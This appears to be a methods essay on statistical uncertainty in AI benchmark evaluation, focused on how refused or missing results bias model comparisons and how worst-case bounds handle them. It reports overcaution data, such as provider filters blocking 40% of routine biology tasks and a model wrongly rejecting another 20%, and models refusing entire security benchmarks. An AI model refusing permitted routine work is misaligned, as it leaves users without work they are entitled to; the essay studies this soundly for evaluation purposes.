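*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over individual items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tests them on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, which it also uses to check how they perform with less data. The first two methods, which ignore the structure of the data, gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they aren't.

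The cluster bootstrap took the structure into account, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful to anyone who has to decide early, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. A prior pulls every estimate towards the same place, so a strong enough prior would make the estimates stable even if they were wrong. Interval coverage would be a better test. The models are available in the HiBayES software package. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the package's use of *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average and moves the estimates for groups with little data further.

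In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, presented at the same conference, Buran and Čadek extended the Rasch model, which comes from educational and psychological testing. The Rasch model gives each AI model one ability and each task one difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a pass. Buran and Čadek added a single parameter for *overdispersion*, which is variation in results beyond what ability, difficulty and independent runs can explain. They fitted the extended model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of the AI models hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

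*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found the same pattern. The version with overdispersion predicted left-out results better by 155 points on a log scale, with a standard error of 21.

Task 5 in the example shows one source of overdispersion. A passed all four runs and B failed all four, but B did as well as A or better on tasks 4 and 6. A single ability parameter per model can't easily explain both results. Without an extra parameter, the Rasch model would treat the four runs on task 5 as four separate pieces of evidence that A is better in general, when they mostly show that A is better at task 5. The task-clustered bootstrap avoids this mistake by treating each task as one unit.

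### Panels that can't support a general claim

Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report bootstrap intervals from ten tasks, but call them "sensitivity intervals" for that set of tasks and state that "Ten clusters do not support population-level intervals".

AstronOS records the decisions made in a long piece of work and passes them to new model sessions. It was tested on ten tasks that involve planning a software update, with three runs of each task per condition. The agent passed 28 of 30 runs with AstronOS and 15 of 30 when it had to reread the source material, a difference of 43.3 percentage points with a bootstrap interval from 10.0 to 76.7. The published results allow a sign-flip test on the ten task differences, which gives p = 0.0625. As in FIRE, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is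 above 0.05.

The ten tasks in Nie and colleagues' experiment came from only two templates, which is a stronger reason for caution than the number of tasks. On the five tasks that gave the agent all the material at once, AstronOS passed 14 of 15 runs and the alternative passed all 15. On the five that spread the material over three sessions, AstronOS passed 14 of 15 and the alternative passed none. If the templates are the independent units, there are only two observations, which are differences in pass rate of −0.07 and 0.93. With a t multiplier of 12.7 for two observations, the interval runs from −5.9 to 6.8, although a difference in pass rate must lie between −1 and 1. The experiment shows a large effect on one kind of task but doesn't measure how common that kind is.

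Refusing to report any interval is too strict for a panel of eight or ten tasks that someone wrote separately. A reader can see from a t interval of −0.12 to 0.62 that A might be much better than B or slightly worse. Without the interval, the reader would have only the difference of 0.25.

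## Tasks a model refuses or never runs

The interval of −0.12 to 0.62 uses only the eight tasks that both models ran. B refused tasks 9 and 10, on which A did worse than on the others. B scores 0.50 if the evaluator leaves these two tasks out of B's average, and 0.40 (16 of 40 runs) if the evaluator counts them as failures. Resampling can't determine which score to use, because that depends on whether the evaluator wants B's pass rate on the tasks it attempted or on all ten.

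### How results go missing

A result can be missing because the model declined the task, the provider's filter blocked the request, the infrastructure failed, or nobody ran the task. A log may show the same blank in all four cases.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by models from refusals by providers' filters. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and on 46 tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. Most refusals came from the filters, which act before the model has reasoned about the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine requests and the model declined 4%. The model's own refusal rate is better calculated from the 60% of requests that reached it, which gives 4 in 60, or about 7%.

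An infrastructure failure, such as a crashed container, is usually not evidence about the model, and the simplest remedy is to run the task again. In *ThunderSync*, a paper on faster training of agents, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) allow a retry only when an infrastructure fault has spoiled an attempt. They keep the same task and random seed, and log every retry. If a task stays unavailable, they call the evaluation incomplete and keep the task in the denominator. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets still count as failures. This rule prevents an evaluator from rerunning only the attempts that went badly.

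Other evaluations count technical faults against the model. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals, unreadable answers and server errors as wrong so that every model has the same denominator. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did the same on Cybench, a set of 39 security challenges with three runs each. MiniMax M3 lost six of its 117 runs to timeouts and other provider errors and scored 76.5%, compared with about 81% if those runs are excluded. Kassianik and colleagues say they are measuring the model and its provider as one system. That suits a customer of that provider, but a different provider might have served the same model without the errors.

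Skipping tasks does little harm if the evaluator chooses them at random, for instance to save money, but it is a bigger problem when earlier results influence the choice. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 203 life-science tasks under a protocol that stopped calling Claude Fable 5 on some tasks because of refusals. The paper notes that nobody observed a refusal on those tasks.

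Refusals can also vary from run to run. If a model refuses a task on every run, the task is *uncovered*, meaning that the model has no usable result on it. If it refuses on only some runs, the task still has a pass share, but the value depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose B had refused two of its four runs at task 9, passed one and failed one. Its pass share would be 0.25 if refusals count as failures and 0.50 if the refused runs are excluded. The 0.50 rests on two runs, which may not be typical. For example, a filter that reacts to an agent's actions might stop the runs closest to a solution and let the aimless ones finish.

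### A failure or a missing result

A refusal is a failure if the evaluation measures what a user gets, and a missing result if it measures what the model could do. Cybench shows how much the results can differ between the two.

Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, so it scored 0%. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on a defensive test in which agents investigate recorded intrusions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 Cybench runs and passed the other 11, so it scored 9.4% but would have scored 100% with refusals left out. Each challenge was run three times, and 11 isn't a multiple of three, so Sol must have refused at least one challenge on some runs and not on others. In later runs, after OpenAI had verified the evaluators' account, Sol scored 87.2%.

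An unverified customer got 9.4%, and a verified one got 87.2%. The 100% covers only the 11 runs that got through. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, since other things may have changed between the two dates. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

There is a good case for counting refusals as failures. A user whose request is refused still has to get the work done some other way. Also, if refusals were excluded from the score, a model that declined every hard task would look nearly perfect.

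The main objection to treating every refusal as a failure is that it makes a cautious model look incapable. This is unfair to the developer, but it is a more serious problem when the test is meant to find dangerous abilities. A reader who took 9.4% as a measure of Sol's hacking skill would have underestimated it by a factor of nine. The rule also penalises correct refusals, such as those on BioSecBench-Refusal's concealed hazards, where the agent is supposed to refuse.

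Leaving refusals out of the score, by contrast, hides them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this problem in social bias tests that score only the content of a model's answers. In these tests, a model can refuse prompts about one nationality more often than prompts about another without changing its bias score.

The objection is valid for ability, but it doesn't affect the claim about service. An evaluator can report both scores, and should print the refusal rate next to them, with the date and account type.

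Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) compared the two rules in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models and measured how well the tests agreed on the models' ranking. They say that scoring a refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding it describes the model when it is willing to do the task. Across the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation rose from 0.252 with refused or empty attempts scored as zero to 0.342 with them excluded (interval for the increase: 0.06 to 0.14). More than half of the increase came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every round of a game about tricking another model into saying a codeword.

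The increase suggests that the zeros reflected both willingness and ability. It doesn't show that exclusion measures ability correctly, because the remaining attempts are not a random sample. One test asked for paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which neither rule treats as a refusal. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across all models, but those may have been the easiest claims to defend.

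### Why refusals are rarely random

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. The usual categories come from the statistician Donald Rubin.

Results are *missing completely at random* when the missing ones are a random subset of all results, as when a server crashes at times unrelated to the tasks. Leaving them out then makes estimates less precise but does not bias them. *Bias and Efficiency Comparison Between Multiple Imputation and Available-Case Analysis* describes this assumption as unrealistic in most applications.

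The term *missing at random* is confusing because the missing and observed values may differ systematically, as long as other recorded information accounts for the differences (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014, *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*). *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of a calculus course with an opening and a final test. Students who do badly on the opening test are more likely to drop out. If dropping out depends on nothing else, then among students with the same opening score, those who stay can represent those who leave.

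Results are *missing not at random* when a result's chance of being missing depends on its own value, even after accounting for the observed data. No general method corrects for this. According to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*, the analyst has to model why results are missing case by case.

Refusals usually belong in this last category, because the feature of a task that triggers a filter, such as an exploit or a toxin, also affects how likely the model is to pass. The resulting bias can go in either direction. A model's average over the remaining tasks is too low if safeguards block the tasks it would do best on, and too high if it declines tasks it can't do.

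Even if refusals are missing at random once the evaluator records each task's subject, this helps only when the model answers some tasks on that subject. The two larger parts of DISCERN contain 32 task families. Claude Fable 5 refused 12 families entirely, answered 16 entirely and was inconsistent on only four. The 12 wholly refused families have no answered tasks to stand in for the refused ones.

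Difficulty didn't explain the refusals either. Huang and colleagues rated each task from 0 to 1 by how badly eight other models did on it. The average was 0.31 for refused tasks and 0.26 for answered ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). Fable refused all ten tasks in one fairly easy group and answered all four in one of the hardest. It also refused four tasks that all eight other models solved perfectly. Huang and colleagues note that a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the results are missing at random.

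*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) classifies safety refusals inconsistently. It first lists them with slow connections and rate limits as causes of results missing completely at random. Later it uses test items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of results missing not at random, which is the better description. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, one judge declined a quarter of the relevance items and another declined none. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered. If two wordings are compared only on answered items, the items may therefore differ between wordings, so the study adds bounds that assume nothing about the missing verdicts.

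### What each treatment assumes

Any claim about all ten tasks implies a guess about what B would have scored on tasks 9 and 10, however those two tasks are handled.

| Treatment | A's rate | B's rate | A's lead | B's implied average on tasks 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the tasks for B only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Use the shared panel | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Count refusals as failures | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
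| Substitute A's results | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Predict from task difficulty | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Dropping the tasks for B alone assumes that B would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful here, since A scored lower on them. The practice is still common. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, ran six models twice on each of 105 command-line tasks. The provider of GPT-6.1 Sol refused seven tasks as possible cybersecurity risks, even on retries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no valid result on 15 tasks, including the same seven. Anthropic's safety classifier refused 12 of the 15, and the model returned empty responses on the other three.

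The published scores leave out missing tasks, so Claude's 47% covers 90 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol's 44% covers 98, while the other four models' scores cover all 105. If the missing tasks counted as failures, Claude would score about 40% and GPT-6.1 Sol about 41%. Claude would lose its lead and be roughly level with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 40% on the full set.

The shared panel, the 90 of 105 tasks on which all six models have results, avoids comparing averages over different tasks. The published totals aren't enough to tell which model leads on these tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate on them could be from 39% to 48%, depending on how it did on the eight tasks for which it has results and Claude doesn't.

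Comparing A and B only on their shared tasks requires no assumption about the missing results if the claim is limited to those tasks. Extending the claim to the full panel requires assuming that A's average lead would have been the same on the refused tasks. This is weaker than assuming that B's pass rate would have been the same, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out of the lead. The assumption can still be wrong if B refuses the kind of task on which it is unusually strong or weak.

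The shared panel also shrinks as more models are compared. Fable answered 110 of DISCERN's 203 tasks, so including it would remove nearly half the benchmark from every other model's score. Comparing each pair of models on the tasks both answered keeps more tasks, but the rankings may be inconsistent, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

Counting refusals as failures involves no guesswork if the estimand is what a user gets, but as an estimate of ability it assumes the lowest possible score on every refused task. It also makes the result look more certain, because the refused tasks enlarge the sample without adding information about what the model can do. With zeros for B on tasks 9 and 10, the sample grows from eight tasks to ten, and the t interval for A's lead runs from just below 0 to 0.60 instead of −0.12 to 0.62.

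BioSecBench-Refusal shows how much excluding blocked runs can raise a pass rate. In one part of the test, agents only had to judge whether a task was acceptable. With GPT-5.5 in one agent program, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model wrongly rejected another 20%. Wintermute and colleagues exclude refused and failed runs from the pass rate, so it can be as high as 40 in 60, or 67%. If blocked runs counted as failures, it could be at most 40%.

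Substituting another model's answer changes the estimand to the performance of a combined service, in which a second model handles the tasks the first one refuses. Huang and colleagues calculated this for DISCERN by replacing Fable's missing results with those of Claude Opus 5. The combination scored 74.9 overall, slightly less than the 75.6 for Opus alone.

The replay also shows that Fable's average on the tasks about verifying an analysis is misleading. Fable averaged 83.8 over the tasks it answered, while Opus, the best of the eight ranked models, averaged 81.7 over all of them. But replacing Opus's results with Fable's wherever Fable had answered lowered the score to 79.1, so Fable must have done worse than Opus, on average, on the tasks both completed. Huang and colleagues rightly report Fable's coverage beside its averages and leave Fable out of the ranking.

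A milder substitution can test how much the missing results matter. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values in models' answers, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common response to that item. If the two results agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these treatments is used, though both could be wrong in the same way.

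### Predicting the missing result

An item-response model uses other models' results to estimate how hard a refused task is. In the Rasch model described earlier, as *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) writes it, the chance P that a model passes a task satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses this as a baseline method:

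1. Find the largest block of models and tasks with no gaps.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each task in the block.
3. Estimate each model's ability from the results it has, and limit it to between −4 and 4. Without a limit, a model that passed everything would have infinite ability.
4. Put the ability and difficulty into the formula to predict a missing result.

The calculation is short when there are only two models. The Rasch model implies that A's odds of passing, P / (1 − P), are the same multiple of B's odds on every task. The Mantel-Haenszel method estimates this multiple by comparing the models within each task and pooling the comparisons. On the shared panel, the estimate is 4.2. A passed three of four runs on task 9, so its odds are 3. B's odds would be 3 / 4.2 = 0.71, and its chance of passing would be 0.42. On task 10, where A passed one of four runs, the same calculation gives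 B a 0.07 chance of passing. B's predicted pass rate on the full panel is then 0.45.

Unlike the shared panel, this method allows for the difficulty of the refused tasks, but it relies on a constant multiple, which the results on tasks 5 and 6 make doubtful. Two models are also too few. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses a related statistical model in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Its experiments required results from at least three models on each task, and it warns that estimates may still be biased when results are missing not at random.

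Treating predictions as data also narrows the interval. With B's predicted pass shares filled in, the t interval for A's lead runs from −0.03 to 0.53, compared with −0.12 to 0.62 for the eight tasks that B ran. Re-estimating the multiple of 4.2 in every bootstrap draw can restore part of the lost width, because it accounts for uncertainty in that estimate. It does not account for the possibility that B refused these two tasks for reasons related to how well it would have done on them.

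## Worst-case bounds for the full panel

To get worst-case bounds, the evaluator calculates B's full-panel pass rate twice, first counting every missing result as a fail and then counting every one as a pass. The rate B would have had without refusing any tasks lies between these two values, so the bounds require no guess about why B refused or how it would have done.

B passed 16 runs on the eight tasks it attempted, and the two refused tasks account for 8 of the 40 planned runs. B's rate is therefore at least 16/40 = 0.40 and at most 24/40 = 0.60. A has results on all ten tasks and a rate of 0.70, so its lead is between 0.10 and 0.30. Dropping tasks, counting refusals as failures, substituting A's results and predicting from difficulty all gave leads within this range.

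### Where the bounds come from

Let μ = m/N be the share of the N tasks on which the model has no result, b its rate on the tasks it covered, and x the unknown average it would have reached on the others. The full-panel rate is a weighted average of the two:

Full-panel rate = (1 − μ)b + μx

Since x lies between 0 and 1, the rate lies between (1 − μ)b and (1 − μ)b + μ. This range has width μ, however well the model did on the tasks it covered. If a model refused only some runs of a task, the same calculation, applied to runs instead of tasks, bounds its pass share on that task. For example, a task with one pass, one fail and two refusals has a pass share between 0.25 and 0.75.

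The economist Charles Manski published this derivation in 1989 for surveys that some people don't answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies it to a May 2024 election poll. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did preferred Donald Trump, so his support among everyone contacted could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

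At the other extreme, *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, was missing only one of 500 GPT responses on its main task, so the bounds on GPT's accuracy were 51.4% and 51.6%.

Worst-case bounds require a result with a known minimum and maximum. For ratings from 1 to M, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give bounds whose width is M − 1 times the missing share. They show that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions. For a quantity with no maximum, such as the cost of finishing a task, one missing result removes the upper bound.

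The evaluator still has to decide which results are missing. *Semantic Apertures* counts an answer in an invalid format as wrong under both bounds, and counts only a technical failure with no answer as missing. Similarly, if the estimand is what a user gets, B's refusals count as failures, no results are missing, and A's lead is 0.30.

The worst-case range for the difference between two models is as wide as the sum of their missing shares. The first model's lead is smallest if it fails all its missing tasks and the second model passes all of its own, and largest in the opposite case. This holds even when both models are missing the same task, because the difference on that task could be anything from −1 to 1.

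In the comparison of command-line agents described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lacked results on 15 of the 105 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol lacked results on seven. Claude's full-panel rate is therefore between 40% and 55%, and Sol's is between 41% and 48%. Claude's lead could be from about −7 to 14 points, so the published results don't show which model is better on the full panel.

A measure that compares two results can't be computed if either is missing. *JudgeSense* compares a judge's verdicts on two wordings of the same request, and one judge refused about a quarter of the relevance requests. If it refused both wordings equally often, between a quarter and half of its pairs would be missing at least one verdict, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds on its agreement rate would equal that share.

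### How large a lead has to be

Suppose A has results on every task and B lacks a share μ of them. Let d be A's lead on the shared panel and a its rate on the tasks B lacks. In the worst case for A, B passes everything it refused:

Lowest lead = (1 − μ)d − μ(1 − a)

This is above zero only if

d > μ(1 − a) / (1 − μ)

In the example, μ is 0.2 and A passed half its runs on tasks 9 and 10, so the threshold is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.125. A's shared lead of 0.25 is twice this threshold. The next table gives the threshold for other cases.

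| Share of tasks B lacks | A's rate there is 0.25 | A's rate there is 0.50 | A's rate there is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A's results on the refused tasks matter because B cannot outscore A on a task that A always passes. A moderate lead usually survives when a tenth of the tasks are missing, but few leads survive when half are missing.

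### Why more runs don't narrow the bounds

If B ran each of its eight tasks a hundred times instead of four, the evaluator would know its rate on those tasks almost exactly, but the range for its full-panel rate would still be 0.20 wide. Adding tasks of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range either, because B would presumably refuse about a fifth of them too.

Economists call this an *identification problem*, as opposed to statistical imprecision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes identification problems as the difficulties that persist when the sample grows without limit. Dominitz and Manski point out that only a different kind of data or an assumption can reduce them. For a refused task, such data could come from a run through a verified account or another provider.

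The bounds also leave out sampling error, so they are not a confidence interval, as *Semantic Apertures* states for its own bounds. Those bounds span 0.2 percentage points because one answer is missing, whereas a 95% confidence interval for a score of about 51% on 500 images extends more than 4 points either way. On a large test, sampling error is greater than the uncertainty from missing results when there are few gaps, but not when there are many refusals.

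### Combining the bounds with a confidence interval

An interval for the full panel has to allow for both. The bootstrap version resamples all N tasks, including the ones B refused:

1. Make two copies of the data. In the low copy, fill in every missing result in the way that hurts A's lead. In the high copy, fill it in the way that helps.
2. Draw N tasks with replacement and keep all the runs of each, as in the task-clustered bootstrap.
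3. Calculate A's average lead on the drawn tasks in each copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th percentile of the low averages and the 97.5th percentile of the high averages.

For a claim about tasks like these, the number of refused tasks has to vary between draws because the long-run refusal rate is uncertain. Two refusals in ten tasks are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Tasks 9 and 10 are both absent from about 11% of draws and appear several times in others.

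The example has only ten tasks, so it uses t limits with a multiplier of 2.26 instead of percentiles. In the low copy, the task differences for tasks 9 and 10 are −0.25 and −0.75, and the average lead is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.163. In the high copy, the two differences are 0.75 and 0.25, and the average lead is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.133.

Lower limit = 0.10 − 2.26 × 0.163 = −0.27

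Upper limit = 0.30 + 2.26 × 0.133 = 0.60

The interval is 0.87 wide, of which only 0.20 comes from the missing results. The rest comes from having ten tasks.

Holding the ten tasks fixed removes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Run noise alone gives each bound a standard error of 0.076, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.45. The estimated bounds of 0.10 and 0.30 are both positive, but four runs per task are too few to be sure that the true lower bound is positive. If the pass shares stayed the same, ten runs per covered task would bring the lower limit of the interval just above zero.

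The filled-in results add no run noise to these figures because every imagined run on a task has the same outcome. This is correct at the two extremes, where a model always passes or always fails a task and so doesn't vary from run to run. If B's true pass probability on both refused tasks were 0.5, four real runs on each would have raised the standard error from 0.076 to 0.084. But A's true lead would then be 0.20, well away from both ends of the range, so the interval would still be more than wide enough.

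In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the bootstrap version with people in place of tasks. They asked nine language models to predict how 430 survey respondents had answered, and compared the errors when the models had different amounts of information about each person. Errors could range from 0 to 1, so they set each missing error to 0 or 1, whichever was worse for the bound in question. They then redrew the 430 people 500 times.

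The worst-case bounds excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, but the combined intervals did so in only 102. The ordinary intervals, which use only the questions answered under both conditions, excluded zero in 117. Allowing for missing answers therefore changed 15 conclusions, many fewer than allowing for the choice of people did. Missing answers had less effect because at least 87% of the answers were available in every comparison.

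One of the 15 findings was that Mistral Small predicted less accurately when it had a person's earlier answers and a summary of their self-description. In the first of two repetitions, the bounds on the increase in error were 0.008 and 0.019. The combined interval ran from −0.005 to 0.032.

### Covering the true value or the whole range

The interval from −0.27 to 0.60 is wider than necessary if the aim is to contain A's true lead. It allows for a 2.5% error at each end, so about 95% of such intervals would contain the whole range from the true low end to the true high end. The true lead is a single value inside that range, so it is easier to cover. In 2000, Joel Horowitz and Manski developed intervals that cover the whole range.

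Imbens and Manski (2004) pointed out in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that if the range is wide compared with the sampling error, the true value can be near only one of its ends. For example, if B would have passed every refused run, A's true lead is at the low end, so the interval could miss it by starting too high but almost certainly not by ending too low. The evaluator can therefore allow the full 5% error at each end, which lowers the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.64 for large samples.

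This shortcut fails when the range is narrow. If no results are missing, the two ends coincide, the true value is near both, and an interval with a multiplier of 1.64 covers it only 90% of the time. An evaluator could then get a shorter interval by losing a result. To prevent this, Imbens and Manski let the multiplier C depend on the width of the range:

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Δ is the width of the range, s is the larger of the standard errors at its two ends, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The solution is the usual 1.96 when Δ = 0, 1.77 when Δ = 0.5s, 1.68 when Δ = s, and close to 1.64 when Δ is 2s or more.

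For A's lead, Δ/s is 0.20/0.163 = 1.22, so C is about 1.66 and the normal interval runs from −0.17 to 0.52 instead of −0.22 to 0.56. With ten tasks, the multiplier should come from the t distribution. The one-sided 95% value of 1.83 gives −0.20 to 0.54, which is slightly too short because the range isn't wide enough to ignore the far end completely. A rough adaptation is to use the t distribution in the equation for C, which raises the multiplier to 1.91 and gives −0.21 to 0.55.

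Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, a working paper published in a journal in 2009, found an unstated condition in the 2004 proof. The method works only if the width of the range can be estimated unusually precisely when it is close to zero. Many economic applications don't meet this condition, for example when the two ends come from separate estimates that can cross by chance. An average with missing results does meet it, because if a model never refuses, no sample contains a refusal and the estimated width is exactly zero. Evaluators can therefore use the 2004 method for refused tasks, subject to the usual doubts about small panels.

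Imbens and Manski leave the choice between the two kinds of interval to the application. A buyer who wants to know A's true lead needs only the narrower one. An evaluator who presents the bounds as the finding should use the wider one. The wider one is also the safe choice if readers might interpret the interval either way, because an interval that covers the whole range also covers the true value.

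### A banking agent with 47 unknown outcomes

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a comparison in which the planned test failed because results were missing, but worst-case bounds still settled part of the question. An AI agent served customers of a simulated bank under three kinds of control. With structural checks, the software carried out any account change the agent proposed in the correct form. With the generative gate, a language model also had to approve the change. With the typed-choice gate, a service that picks from fixed categories made that decision instead.

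The main schedule had 90 tasks with three attempts under each control, or 810 episodes. One exploratory schedule added 90 episodes with another model, and a second added 180 in which the agent had to find the bank's documents by keyword search. All 1,080 scheduled episodes ended, but only 1,033 had a known outcome. If a model reached its output limit without producing anything usable, the episode counted as a failure. Other malformed responses and communication failures left the outcome unknown.

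These are the results of the main schedule:

| Control | Successes out of 270 | Unknown | Lowest and highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | 121 | 10 | 44.8% to 48.5% |
| Generative gate | 81 | 7 | 30.0% to 32.6% |
| Typed-choice gate | 70 | 7 | 25.9% to 28.5% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the three controls rank in the same order however the unknown episodes would have turned out. Even with seven more successes, the typed-choice gate would have had 77, fewer than the 81 already known for the generative gate. Its success rate is therefore 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points lower than the generative gate's.

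The planned test of that difference required known outcomes for all three attempts under both gates on all 90 tasks. Khatchadourian did not run it because 14 of the 540 episodes (2.6%), spread over 13 tasks, had unknown outcomes. On the other 77 tasks, the typed-choice gate scored 3.0 points lower, with a bootstrap interval from −7.8 to 1.7. That interval includes zero, although the worst-case bounds exclude it. Khatchadourian rightly sees no contradiction, because the bounds describe the scheduled episodes and the interval describes sampling variation on a selected set of tasks.

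A claim about new tasks has to combine the worst-case bounds with the sampling error. The width of the bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the standard error for the full schedule is similar, the one-sided 95% upper limit, calculated from the bound of −1.5 points, would be about +2.5 points, so the order of the two gates could easily be different on other tasks. The advantage of structural checks over the generative gate is more secure. Its bounds are 12.2 and 18.5 points, and the same rough calculation gives a lower limit of about 6 points.

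This measures only completed work. A gate that correctly stops an improper transaction can also lower the success rate, and the study has no independent labels showing which actions were proper.

In the schedule with keyword search, 21 of 180 outcomes were unknown, 18 of them because of a limit on request size. Structural checks came first under every assignment of the unknown outcomes. But the difference between the typed-choice and generative gates could be anywhere from −3.3 to 10.0 points, so the bounds don't determine which of the two ranks higher. The average over the complete tasks favours the typed-choice gate by 1.9 points, but it is a poor substitute for the bounds because episodes with very long requests are unlikely to be typical.

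Another part of the study shows that missing results can be closely tied to the difficulty of a case. The generative gate was given 40 proposed referrals without the current date. It approved 20, sent 3 for review and gave no usable decision on 17 because it reached its output limit. The approval rate was 87% among completed decisions. For all 40 referrals, the rate would be 50% if none of the 17 were approved and 93% if all of them were.

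### Are the extremes too extreme?

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that the worst case is implausible. For A's lead to be only 0.10, B would have to pass all eight runs on tasks 9 and 10, after passing half its runs on the other tasks. A model with a 50% chance of passing each run would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that some researchers regard an analysis without any assumptions as nihilistic, because it ignores credible information.

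They answer that worst-case bounds aren't nihilistic when little is known about why the results are missing. Provider filters are such a case, since evaluators rarely know what triggers them. The true rate can also be close to one of the bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Cybench left bounds of 9.4% and 100% on its success rate, and it later scored 87.2% with a verified account. An evaluator who had ruled out the top of the range as unrealistic would have been wrong.

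Manski also argues that scientists who want people to trust their findings should be honest about what they don't know. He thinks researchers avoid reporting bounds partly because other scientists and the public reward definite answers. He calls the result *incredible certitude*, meaning precise conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions. A leaderboard that prints one score for a model with many refusals is an example, unless it states the assumptions behind the score.

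Bounds alone don't show which values inside the range are plausible. A *tipping-point analysis* helps by finding how extreme the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. Let x be B's average on tasks 9 and 10. A's lead on the full panel is then 0.30 − 0.20x. For these exact ten tasks, the 95% interval extends 0.15 either way, so it excludes zero as long as x is below 0.75. To change the conclusion, B would have had to score much higher on the two refused tasks than its average of 0.50 on the other eight, and higher than A's 0.50 on the same two tasks. A reader who finds that unlikely can conclude that A is better on these ten tasks.

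There is no such tipping point for a claim about tasks like these in general. Even if B had failed every refused run, the t interval would still start just below zero. The panel has too few tasks to support a general claim, and knowing B's missing results wouldn't change that.

Khatchadourian used a similar check on older records. In repeated runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same cases, its final decisions agreed 5.0 points more often than the steps it took to reach them. But the software that read the decisions had sometimes inserted a default answer without recording it. In the worst case, inserted defaults in 16 of the 300 episodes (5.3%) would bring the gap to zero. The real number is unknown, so the check only shows how much of this error the finding could withstand.

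The other reply to the objection is to restrict the missing values explicitly. Dominitz and Manski recommend *bounded-variation* assumptions, which limit how far the average of the missing results can be from the average of the observed ones. An evaluator could also set a ceiling on B's rate on the refused tasks. The next table shows how some restrictions affect A's lead when both tasks are given the same value.

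| B's average on tasks 9 and 10 | A's lead | 95% interval for these ten tasks | 95% interval for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Within 0.25 of its 0.50 elsewhere | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.54 |
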